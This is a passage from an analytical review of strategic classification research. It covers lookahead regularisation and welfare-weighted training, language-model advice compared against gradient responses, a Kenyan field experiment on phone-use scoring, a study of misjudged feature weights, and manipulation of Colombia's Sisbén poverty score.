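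The predictor itself could not provide this estimate, because a flexible predictor can take almost any value where there are no data. Training could therefore remove the penalty by making the predictor predict high outcomes there, whether or not they were realistic.

The interval model has to be accurate for people's features after they move, but outcomes are known only for their original features. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore reweight the original records. They train a logistic regression to distinguish moved records from original ones and use its odds as weights. If moved records outnumber originals by three to one in some region, each original record there counts three times. This correction relies on the invariance assumption and cannot help in a region with no original records.

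Each part of the method depends on the others, so training goes round in a loop:

1. Fit the predictor for accuracy alone.
2. Move every record along the predictor's gradient.
3. Train the logistic regression on the original and moved records, and calculate the weights.
4. Fit the interval model to the weighted records.
5. Refit the predictor with the penalty, and return to step 2.

The experiments used five or ten rounds.

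### Curves, wine and diabetes

The first experiment has one feature and a known true curve, h(x) = −0.8x² + 0.5x + 0.1, which peaks at about 0.31. Rosenfeld and colleagues drew 25 points centred on −0.8, to the left of the peak, and compared lookahead with ordinary training at three step sizes. The improvement rate is the share of test points whose outcome improves after the move.

| η | Training | Prediction error | Improvement rate | Average change in outcome |
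|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Ordinary | 0.349 | 86% | +1.11 |
| 0.75 | Lookahead | 0.351 | 86% | +1.11 |
| 1.25 | Ordinary | 0.342 | 14% | −0.26 |
| 1.25 | Lookahead | 0.424 | 71% | +1.07 |
| 3.5 | Ordinary | 0.342 | 0% | −35.13 |
| 3.5 | Lookahead | 0.675 | 57% | +0.60 |

All the rates are sevenths, so the test set probably had seven points, and 71% means five of them.

The limit on safe steps from the earlier hiring example, 2/L, explains this pattern. The slope of this curve changes by 1.6 per unit of distance, so the limit is 1.25, the middle step size in the experiment. With the exact curve as the score, a step of that size moves every point to its mirror image across the peak, where the outcome is the same as before. Small errors in the fitted curve then determine whether people gain or lose. At η = 3.5, the exact curve would move a point from −0.8 to 5.4 and lower its outcome by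 20.

Rosenfeld and colleagues present the largest step as a case where their method fails, because the moved points are so far from the data that reweighting cannot produce reliable intervals. Lookahead still did far better at this step than ordinary training, but its prediction error was twice as large, and three of the seven points did not improve.

The second experiment uses 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each. The model that stands in for the truth is fitted to all the wines and includes a squared term for every measurement, while the predictor is linear and is trained on only about 30% of them. To make the task harder, Rosenfeld and colleagues selected this sample by alcohol and malic acid, the two measurements with a curved relation to the outcome.

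When every measurement could change, changes guided by an ordinarily trained predictor already improved the wines, and lookahead improved them further but somewhat reduced accuracy. Lookahead helped more when only some measurements could change. In that case, changes guided by the most accurate ordinary predictor made the wines worse on average and improved only about 40% of them. Lookahead raised the improvement rate to 100% with little or no loss of accuracy. It changed the weights on the changeable measurements, sometimes reversing their sign, and slightly adjusted the other weights to keep the predictions accurate.

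These percentages come from a test set of only about 13 wines, a quarter of the sample, so the increase was from roughly five wines to all of them.

The outcome was also probably not wine quality. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, which holds the data, describes them as chemical analyses of wines from three grape varieties. The "quality" score is therefore probably the number assigned to each variety, and a wine that "improved" would have become chemically more like wine from a different grape. This does not affect the experiment as a test of the algorithm, but the results are not evidence about how to make better wine.

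The third experiment predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients and lets only body mass index and a blood measurement change. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the blood measurement as a T-cell count. It is a noisy predictor, so ordinary training gives it little weight. Lookahead gave it more weight, and the simulated patients did better with almost no loss of accuracy. With a curved predictor, the advice differed between patients and tended to move them towards regions where the interval model was more certain.

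The experiment does not show that changing the blood measurement would help anyone, because the stand-in treats every association in the records as an effect. The experiment therefore assumes invariance instead of testing it. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer the wine and diabetes results only as illustrations and warn against drawing specific conclusions from them.

The conference reviewers of Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper raised the same problem. One considered it too unrealistic to assume access to the true function. Others asked how a user should choose η and how much of the gain would remain if the invariance assumption were false.

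The area chair who accepted Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper as a borderline case questioned whether one model should both predict and advise. A winemaker could use one tool to predict quality and a separate causal analysis to decide what to change. Separating the two tasks is a good solution when the decision-maker controls how people get advice. It is less helpful for a published heart-risk calculator or credit score, since people will treat the predictor as advice anyway.

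### Balancing accuracy, improvement and underestimation

Lookahead penalises a predictor for moves that might make people worse off, but it gives no extra credit for large improvements. Xie and Zhang's training method does, and it also penalises scores that underestimate people. It minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × improvement loss + λ₂ × underestimation loss

All three losses use negative logarithms, which grow quickly as a probability approaches zero. The prediction loss compares the score with people's present labels. The improvement loss averages −log h(x′), so it falls as people become better qualified, and it counts a person twice if their qualification has dropped. The underestimation loss adds −log f(x) for everyone whose score is below their true chance of being qualified.

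Their theorem shows that accuracy, improvement and fair scores are guaranteed to agree only under narrow conditions, so the decision-maker balances the three by setting λ₁ and λ₂.

Xie and Zhang tested the method on 10,000 synthetic records, 20,000 Californian income records and 1,000 German credit records. The classifier was a logistic regression, and a three-layer neural network represented h. They set the cost of moving at five times the squared distance for the synthetic data and at the squared distance for the real data. For people who know only the slope, these costs correspond to η = 0.1 and η = 0.5.

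The table gives averages over 20 runs. "Total" is Xie and Zhang's measure of total welfare, which combines the other three columns.

| Data | Training | Total | Accuracy | Improvement | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.09 | −0.22 |
| Synthetic | Lookahead | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Synthetic | Three-part | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| California income | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
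| California income | Lookahead | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| California income | Three-part | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| German credit | Lookahead | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| German credit | Three-part | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Two methods that train for equal improvability and bounded-effort fairness scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on the first two datasets. On the German data, all the methods performed about the same, though ordinary training did slightly better.

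For every method on the synthetic data, the published total is 0.17 to 0.19 higher than the sum of its published parts. With either figure, the methods rank in the same order and the new method leads ordinary training by about 0.3.

The totals don't show who gains and who loses. On the Californian data, the new method's whole advantage comes from improvement, while underestimation gets worse. On the German data, it halves underestimation but is less accurate and brings slightly less improvement. Adding the three numbers gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of improvement, and a decision-maker or an applicant might reasonably weigh them differently.

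The comparison also favours the new method because Xie and Zhang tuned λ₁ and λ₂ to maximise total welfare, trying values up to 2, but set the corresponding weight for lookahead and the two fairness methods at 0.1. Those methods were not designed to maximise total welfare either. Lookahead's results are almost identical to ordinary training's, perhaps only because a weight of 0.1 was too small to have much effect.

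Unlike the lookahead experiments, Xie and Zhang's simulations train the classifier directly against the network that stands in for the truth. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept their stand-in model out of training and used it to evaluate the results, so their method had to estimate outcomes from a limited sample. If Xie and Zhang's network misrepresents what makes people qualified, the classifier learns to encourage the wrong changes, and the simulation counts them as improvement.

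Some findings depend less on tuning. When Xie and Zhang rewarded only average improvement on the synthetic data, some people became less qualified, which can happen according to the theory. This stopped when they added the penalty for declines and gave it enough weight.

Xie and Zhang compared groups by demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal improvability and bounded effort, and found that the method with the highest total welfare was not reliably fair by these measures. Its objective does not take groups into account, so it can raise the total by helping the people whose welfare is easiest to improve.

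### Advice from language models

All these simulations assume that people know the slope of the score, but someone who wants a loan may instead ask a chatbot what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang tested whether the gradient model would still describe people who followed such advice.

The simulations covered 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance. In each setting, a logistic classifier scored people on two to five changeable features. A language model received a person's features in a prompt and chose how much effort to put into each one, and in which direction. The prompt gave the penalty for effort e on a feature as e²/2 and the reward as the rise in the person's chance of success, but it did not describe the classifier.

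Xie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o (October 2024 version), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), all since superseded. They compared the models' advice with a normalised gradient response, in which people know the exact direction of the slope. The table shows the average rise in score.

| Setting | Gradient response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
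| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Advice from models without access to the classifier did about as well as the gradient response, or slightly worse, except for loans. Xie and colleagues conclude that the gradient model is a reasonable proxy for the average effect of such advice.

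The loan result is a large exception. In the gradient response, most of the effort went into taking out more real-estate loans and some into lowering monthly income, because both raised the fitted classifier's score. The language models gave more conventional advice: reduce debt, earn more and use less of one's credit limit. When Xie and colleagues also used the fitted classifier as the measure of true qualification, this advice made people slightly less qualified on average, apparently because the classifier gives income a negative weight. This drop is better evidence that the classifier measures qualification poorly than that the advice was bad.

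The public-assistance setting has a similar problem. People qualify by having a low income, so the simulation counts a cut in income as becoming more qualified. Nearly all the effort in the gradient response goes into lowering income, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 recommend even larger income cuts.

At the individual level, the gradient model fits less well. The normalised gradient of a logistic score is the same everywhere, so it gives all 1,000 people the same plan. The language models' advice varied from person to person and usually spread effort more evenly. In the hiring setting, the gradient response put almost all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o's advice divided most of it between computer skills and education. One exception was GPT-5's law school advice, which concentrated on the entrance exam even more than the gradient response did.

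GPT-5's average plan was the closest to the gradient response in three settings but the furthest from it in the other two, so newer models do not clearly match the theory more closely.

Xie and colleagues also report that the advice was about as fair as the gradient response, meaning that the gaps between groups in average gains were similar. They base this on 15 comparisons, in each of which at least one of the three models produced a gap within 0.03 of the gap under the gradient response. This test is lenient because a person asks one model, not the best of three. For example, in hiring, the gap in score gains was 0.015 under the gradient response and 0.078 under GPT-4o's advice.

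### Problems with the effort weights

In this simulation, the same effort changes some features more than others. A person's new features are x + We, where x is their original features, e is their effort on each feature, and W is a diagonal matrix of weights that give the change in each feature per unit of effort.

Xie and colleagues want causal features to be harder to change than non-causal ones. Under their formula, a larger weight makes a feature easier to change, and the weights they list are smaller for causal features, as intended. In the loan setting, the weights are 0.5 for debt ratio and income, 2 for card use and the number of credit lines, and 1 for real-estate loans. They write that causal features have larger weights, but this is probably a mistake in the description rather than in the values.

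A second discrepancy, in the length of the published efforts, is harder to explain. With a cost of half the squared effort, the best effort is W times the normalised gradient. Both law school weights are 0.5, so the effort there should have a length of 0.5. The published efforts are 0.450 for undergraduate marks and 0.893 for the entrance exam, and their combined length is 1. The efforts in the other four settings also have a length of about 1, whatever the weights. Xie and colleagues may have rescaled the efforts or left the weights out of this calculation. Either would affect how far the simulated people move, and leaving the weights out would also change the direction they move in.

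The prompts give the cost of effort but not the weights, so a language model cannot infer from them that a unit of effort changes the number of credit lines four times as much as the debt ratio. This missing information may explain some of the difference between the model's plan and the gradient response.

The models were not given the classifier, so their advice would have been the same if the decision-maker had published a different one. A lender that used lookahead regularisation to encourage improvement would not change the behaviour of people who followed this advice, because the advice depends on what a chatbot has learned about lenders in general.

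### Newer models and hard rules

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related task, explaining why a request had been refused under exact rules such as those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. Unlike the models in the 2025 simulation, these models were usually given the rules.

In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules the family out. The explanation from one model, Gemma-4-12B, included only the assets. It was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would still be refused for owning the home.

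Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it mentions would reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the share of valid explanations ranged from 23% to 99% across the 20 models. The five most advanced commercial models scored between 92% and 99%. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine sets of results from reasoning or frontier models fell below 80%.

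These rates are upper limits on how often the advice would work, because an explanation can include the right facts but not how to change them. The default prompt was also for a short audit-log explanation, not advice to the applicant.

The study does not compare the models with the gradient response. In cases like the housing one, the gradient response offers little to compare them with, because correcting only one of two disqualifying facts leaves the decision unchanged and gives the family no gradient to follow. A person who reads the rules can still work out that both facts have to change.

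### When the training rule is also the test

Most methods that prepare a classifier for adaptation build a response rule into training. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), for example, includes a model of people's responses in the training objective and adjusts the classifier by differentiating through it. If the test simulates people's responses with the same rule, a good result shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people behave that way.

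Suppose a decision-maker facing the quadratic curve from the first lookahead experiment uses an estimate of η to choose a slope that should move someone at −0.8 exactly to the peak. If the estimate is right, the person's outcome rises by 0.99. If people really move half as far as predicted, it rises by 0.74. If they move twice as far, it does not change, and if they move three times as far, it falls by 2.97. A simulation that uses the same estimate to model people's responses will show a gain of 0.99 in every case.

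The tests of lookahead counterfactual fairness also have this weakness. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* allows for uncertainty about people's costs but explicitly leaves out behaviour that departs from the assumed best response.

Simulations of this kind can refute general claims, since one example is enough to show that an accurate predictor can make people worse off, or that maximising average improvement can harm some of them. They can also show which assumptions a result is sensitive to, as comparing three step sizes does for lookahead. But the size of a simulated gain, such as the rise from 40% to 100% on wine, depends on the response rule and stand-in the researchers chose.

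A few studies test a method on responses it was not trained for. Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained with the wrong η on the diabetes data, though everyone in that test still followed the gradient. Geary and colleagues changed the response rule itself between training and testing. They found that a network trained for the gradient response can be less accurate than one trained as if people did not adapt, which a test using only the gradient response could not have shown.

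Changing the rule in this way shows whether a method is fragile, but it replaces one assumption about people with another. Xie and Zhang warn that their method could fail, with unexpected results, if its estimate of people's behaviour is wrong, and they recommend collecting data on how real people respond.

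## Experiments with people

In every simulation described so far, people responded according to a rule that a researcher chose or advice from a language model. A field experiment in Kenya recorded what 1,557 people did when a scoring rule set their pay. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported early results, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a fuller analysis.

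### Pay for looking like a high earner

The experiment imitates digital credit, in which a lender's app records how people use their phones and turns the record into a credit score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for using their phones like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner.

The participants were adults in Nairobi who owned a smartphone. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts and battery charging. Every week the app offered a "challenge", which the researchers assigned at random. There were three kinds:

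- In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did.
- In simple challenges, they earned or lost money for one behaviour. One challenge paid 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call, up to a limit.
- In complex challenges, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw the weights behind the guess and others did not.

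Participants had to accept a challenge before seeing it, so its content could not affect who accepted. The analysis also required participants to upload their data at the end of the week, and the content could still affect who did that.

This design is close to a direct test of the gradient response. The payment in a complex challenge was a linear score with weights β, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping at a cutoff. With a quadratic cost and cost matrix C, the gradient response is

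x′ = x + C⁻¹β

### Which way people moved

The ordinary rule for spotting high earners rewarded making calls and receiving texts, and deducted money for sending texts. The table shows how participants' weekly phone use differed from that in control weeks, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for each, in cents | +0.625 | −0.395 | +0.065 |
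| Change with weights hidden | −4.7 (8.3) | +12.5 (13.4) | +17.4 (22.1) |
| Change with weights shown | +13.7 (12.9) | −17.5 (11.0) | −6.5 (18.8) |

Two of the three averages moved the wrong way when the weights were hidden, and two moved the right way when the weights were shown. But every change is less than twice its standard error, so none is clearly different from zero.

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as an empirical demonstration that people may put effort into the wrong direction. The income table in that paper shows the same pattern as the one above and is just as noisy. With hidden weights, participants made 6.6 fewer calls and sent 14.4 more texts, but the standard errors of 9.9 and 16.4 are too large for these results to demonstrate anything by themselves.

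The later analysis gives better support because it pools all the complex challenges. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded when the weights were hidden, compared with 75.4% when they were shown.

When the weights were hidden, about 14% of the estimated changes were statistically significant in the right direction and 21% in the wrong one, whereas chance alone would make about 5% significant in total. People therefore seem to have acted on their own guesses about the rule, and the guesses were often wrong. For instance, someone might reasonably guess that high earners send more texts, but this rule deducted money for sending them. When the weights were shown, 17% of the estimates were significant in the right direction and only 3.5% in the wrong one.

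These percentages are shares of the estimated average changes in behaviour, so they do not mean that three-quarters of participants moved in the right direction. The same people also appear in several of the estimates.

Participants who saw the weights had more help than most loan applicants get. The app gave them the payment formula in plain words, with rounded amounts, and a calculator with sliders to try different behaviours. According to the 2020 paper, when participants joined, staff also discussed with them how to change each type of behaviour. A lender that only publishes its weights should probably expect applicants to respond less accurately.

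### What each change cost

A decision-maker needs the cost matrix C to predict how far people will move. Björkegren and colleagues estimated it from the simple challenges. For each behaviour, they varied the payment at random and measured how much the behaviour changed from the same person's control weeks. Under a quadratic cost, a payment of β per unit changes the behaviour by β/c, where c is the behaviour's cost coefficient, so a large response to a small payment means that c is low.

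The third column of this table is 1/c, the weekly change the model predicts for a typical person who earns one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Cost coefficient c | Predicted increase for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
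| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order makes sense because texts are cheaper than calls, and people control what they send more easily than what they receive. By this measure, getting one more person to text is about 170 times as hard as sending one more text.

The individual estimates are uncertain. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. All five behaviours that the paper lists in detail rose when participants earned money for them, but none of the increases is significant at the 5% level. Taken together, the effects of paying for a behaviour on that behaviour are very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The 2020 paper reported much smaller p-values for some of the same estimates, but the later standard errors allow for the same person appearing in several weeks.

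Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. Participants paid for missing incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring. But only 5.4% of such cross-effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, so the researchers set all the off-diagonal entries of C to zero. In theory, linked costs can determine whether a rule makes people more or less qualified, but this experiment was too small to measure them.

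A decision-maker that cannot run an experiment might ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyan phone users would respond to payments (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026, online appendix). Their answers implied a cost of 3.8 for sending a text, about a hundred times the experimental estimate, and 5.4 for making a call, about eleven times the experimental estimate.

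Even these poor guesses may be useful. For the income rule with published weights, the model predicted that using the guessed costs would achieve about 80% of the error reduction from using the measured costs. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the guessed costs gave no improvement.

### How far people moved

The gradient model implies that doubling a payment doubles the change in behaviour. The random payments in the simple challenges test this, because the largest was eight times the smallest positive one. When Björkegren and colleagues pooled the behaviours, the response was roughly linear in the payment, which supports a quadratic cost as an approximation.

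People responded less to penalties than to rewards, though few participants faced penalties. Under the gradient model, a fine of one cent per text should reduce texting by as much as a payment of one cent per text raises it. But someone who sends only ten texts a week can cut at most ten, and this limit may explain part of the weaker response to penalties.

The income challenge is a much weaker test of step length because its rewards were small. At the estimated costs, the best response to the ordinary rule was to send 11 fewer texts, receive 2 more and make 1 more call. This would have earned a participant about 5 cents, and the effort would have offset half of that gain. The observed changes were all within about one standard error of these predictions, but they were also consistent with no response.

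The same calculation shows how costs change the direction of the best response. The plain gradient of the income rule points mostly towards making more calls, because calls have the largest weight. Once costs are included, the best response is mostly to send fewer texts. A modeller who used a single step size η for all features would have wrongly expected people to respond mostly by making more calls.

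### Differences between people

Some participants changed their behaviour much more than others for the same payment. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that changing behaviour was twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of this ability as for a person at the 10th. The 2020 estimate was 2.5 times. The ratio depends partly on how strongly the researchers shrank noisy individual estimates towards the average.

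The decision-maker could not easily have predicted who would move furthest. In an early analysis, self-rated technical skill explained more of the variation than any other characteristic, yet participants who called their skills advanced found it only 9% easier to move.

The easier a behaviour was to change on average, the more people differed in how much they changed it, in nearly the same proportion. This fits a model in which each person has one number g for their general ability to adapt, and changes each feature by g times the average response.

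These differences are also why adaptation is a problem for prediction with a linear score. If everyone had the same g, everyone's score would rise by the same amount, and the decision-maker could subtract that amount from the constant. When g varies, a high score may belong to someone who has the trait or to someone who adapts easily, and changing the constant can't separate the two.

### A rule that allows for adaptation

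The researchers used their estimates to build what they call a strategy-robust rule. It chooses the weights β and the constant α to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + gC⁻¹β))²

where y is the payment the decision-maker would like to make, based on the participant's income or other trait, and x is the phone use recorded without incentives. An ordinary rule minimises the same expression without the term gC⁻¹β. The comparison rule was LASSO, a common form of linear regression that keeps only the most useful features.

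For one feature with weight β and cost c, adapting raises a person's score by gβ²/c. Halving the weight halves the information the rule gets from that feature but cuts the distortion to a quarter, because people change the feature half as much and each unit of change counts half as much. It therefore helps to reduce the weights on features that people can change easily. In the income challenge, the robust rule cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and stopped using the number of texts received. It added a deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change, and kept most of the reward for calls.

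The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in participants' payments, pooled over all the traits.

| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The two rules performed about equally well when the weights were hidden, but the robust rule's error was 11% lower when they were published, a difference more than twice its standard error. For the income challenge alone, the robust rule also did better with published weights, at $3.48 compared with $3.68, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

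Publishing the ordinary rule's weights raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rule, but they compare the published robust rule with the hidden ordinary one. Publishing the robust rule's weights raised its own error by 11%. By either measure, allowing for adaptation at least halved the increase in error from publishing the weights.

The model of behaviour was less accurate than this success suggests. It predicted that publishing the ordinary rule would raise the error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close. The 2026 appendix suggests that the method works by avoiding weights that would lead to a lot of gaming, so it may not need precise estimates of how much people will game the rule. If so, a rough model of adaptation can help a decision-maker, as long as it correctly identifies which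 features are easiest to change.

The pooled result probably overstates the benefit for a typical score. The researchers preferred traits for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this favours traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. Some traits were also measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person sent in their first week. In the 2020 paper, phone use explained 76% of the variation in a measure of phone activity but only 2% of that in income. A rule that predicts well has larger weights, so people have more to gain by responding to it.

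All the adaptation in this experiment was gaming, because sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income and the researchers judged each payment against the trait recorded at the start. The experiment therefore cannot test the invariance assumption or show whether people would choose improvement over gaming if both were available.

### When people misjudge the weights

Showing people a classifier's weights does not ensure that they use them correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues model such mistakes by assuming that people best respond to distorted weights w(θ) instead of the true weights θ, which are positive and add up to 1.

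One possible distortion comes from research on how people judge probabilities. The Prelec function is

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

where γ = 1 means no distortion and smaller values mean more. With the features in order of importance, the perceived weight of the first is p(θ₁). The perceived weight of the second is p(θ₁ + θ₂) − p(θ₁), and so on.

Suppose a college gives a CV a weight of 0.7 and a cover letter a weight of 0.3, and accepts applicants who score at least 70. With γ = 0.5, applicants perceive the weights as 0.55 and 0.45, so they underrate the more important feature and overrate the less important one. The formula also depends on the order of the features. If the cover letter came first, the perceived weights would be about 0.67 for the CV and 0.33 for the letter, a much smaller distortion.

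The table shows two applicants who use the first pair of perceived weights and take what they think is the shortest route to the cutoff.

| | Strong cover letter | Strong CV |
|---|---|---|
| CV and cover letter marks | 60 and 80 | 80 and 40 |
| True score | 66 | 68 |
| Perceived score | 69 | 62 |
| Distance they move | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| True score afterwards | 67 | 76 |

The applicant with the strong cover letter thinks the cutoff is near, does too little and is refused. The applicant with the strong CV moves more than four times as far as the 2.6 needed and is accepted. If this applicant could move no further than 10, they would give up, even though a move of 2.6 would have got them a place.

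With a fixed rule, misjudging the weights can only reduce the number of people accepted. Anyone who gets in despite the mistake could also have got in by responding correctly, but the reverse is not true. Whether the decision-maker benefits depends on who drops out. Suppose 100 people miss the cutoff because of their mistake, and each right or wrong acceptance matters equally. If 60 of them are unqualified, the decision-maker avoids 60 wrong acceptances and loses 40 right ones. If 60 are qualified, it would have been better off facing people who were better at gaming. (The conditions printed in the paper's proposition are the other way round, but its proof supports this version.)

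A decision-maker that knows about the mistake can adjust its rule, but this may not remove the loss. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' simulations, the decision-maker still did worse with the best rule for people who misjudged the weights than with the best rule for people who judged them correctly. Qualified people were better off on the whole, because the adjusted rule accepted some of them without their having to make any effort.

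### Ten hours to prepare an application

The same researchers tested for this mistake with 100 US participants recruited through the website Prolific. Participants imagined advising a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the weight the system gave each feature. Each participant saw either two or four features, with either similar or clearly unequal weights.

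The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important feature.

| Features and weights | Participants | Found a best plan | Average hours on the most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 | – |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 | – |
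| Two, unequal | 24 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Four, unequal | 24 | 1 | 3.9 |

Most participants did well when the weights were similar but badly when they were unequal. With four unequal features, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important one, although the best plan was to spend none on it. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important, and that more features and unequal weights make this worse.

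The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that people like to divide their time evenly. An even split is a best plan in both conditions with similar weights and a poor one in both conditions with unequal weights, so someone who ignored the chart and split their time evenly would produce much the same pattern of successes and failures. Participants did not ignore the chart completely, since they moved 29% of the way from an even split to the best plan with two unequal features, and 25% of the way with four. By this measure, the extra features made little difference. With four features, the average answer was further from the best plan mainly because an even split was further from it.

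The researchers recognise that some participants may simply have wanted to spend some time on every feature. To distinguish this from misjudging the features' weights, a study would have to ask people how important they think each feature is, as well as how they would spend their time.

A second pattern contradicts the gradient model more directly. When two features had similar weights, the participants who missed the best plan all spent too long on the CV, which started with a lower mark than the cover letter. Under a linear score, a low starting mark is no reason to spend more time on a feature. These participants seem to have been trying to fix a weakness.

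The study is small, and the task was hypothetical. Participants earned $16 an hour whatever they answered, so they had little reason to work out the best plan, and most finished in about five and a half minutes. The study could show that people divided their effort poorly, but not how much effort they would choose to make, because they had to spend all ten hours. It also couldn't test whether they would move in a direction that lowered their score, because every feature had a positive weight.

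### A looser gradient response

The two experiments support a weaker version of the gradient response:

x′ = x + gC⁻¹β̂

Here β̂ is the weights as the individual perceives them, C describes how hard each feature is to change on average, and g is the individual's ability to adapt. The usual model is the special case in which everyone perceives the weights correctly, all features are equally hard to change, and g is the same for everyone.

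The gradient model's assumption about direction holds only on average, and only when people can see the weights. The Kenyan participants mostly moved the right way when they had the formula and a calculator, but often moved the wrong way when they had neither. The college study suggests that even people who can see the weights spread their effort too evenly.

The results partly support the assumption about step size. Changes in phone use were roughly proportional to the payment, as the model predicts, but the constant of proportionality differed enormously between behaviours. A decision-maker therefore has to measure it for each feature, or at least find out which features are easiest to change.

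The assumption that everyone has the same step size does not hold. This matters most to a decision-maker with a linear score, because equal step sizes would raise everyone's score by the same amount, which would not harm the predictions. Neither analysis compares step sizes between groups such as women and men, and that comparison is needed to apply the theorems on fairness.

Both experiments used linear scores with no cutoff, so they cannot show whether people follow the local slope of a curved score or stop adapting once they expect to be accepted. The gradient response and the full best response differ most when the score is curved or has a cutoff.

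## Observations of scoring systems in use

Records from scoring systems in use show how people behave when a lot is at stake, but they rarely show what people would have done without the score. In the Kenyan experiment, participants could earn at most about $10 for a week's score. In Colombia, a poverty score decided whether a family got subsidised health insurance, and officials kept millions of the score records.

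### Bunching in Colombia's poverty score

Colombians call the system Sisbén. Interviewers went door to door asking about each household's housing, utilities, schooling, members and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for the insurance, so people benefited from a low score.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studies the first version, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Their 2010 working paper covers about 18 million people in towns and cities. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews jumped before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number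 of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and this drop grew in later years.

To test whether manipulation caused the drop, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no reason to look poor. None of these surveys shows a drop at 47, so it is unlikely that the formula or the 1999 recession caused it. Interviewers also didn't shift towards poorer towns or neighbourhoods over time in a way that could explain it.

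### Who moved the scores

Much of the evidence from Colombia suggests that local officials changed the features, whereas models of strategic classification assume that the individual who wants the benefit changes them.

Most recorded scores match the formula's result for the recorded answers, so whoever cheated usually changed the answers and not the final score. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose files were suspiciously similar to others from the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records showed the same schooling, earnings, possessions, supervisor, data-entry clerk and score (31). Families copying their neighbours could hardly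 have produced so many matching records.

Elections provide separate evidence. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous race had been closer by one standard deviation. The closeness of the race made no difference in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or a preferred successor. The drop was slightly smaller in towns where more people read the main national newspaper, but this evidence is weaker because it compares different towns.

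Camacho and Conover also mention stories of families cheating by hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. All of this is gaming, since a false answer does not change how poor a family is.

If officials change the scores, whether a family's score changes depends on how much a vote is worth to the official and how likely the official is to get caught. It depends little on how hard it would be for the family to change the score on its own. Two equally poor families could therefore get different scores because one lived in a town with a close election.

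Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that cheating changed the scores of three million people in a country of about 40 million. People who qualified only because of false scores received money that would otherwise have gone to others. But if the formula would have wrongly excluded some of these people, lowering their scores may have done some good.

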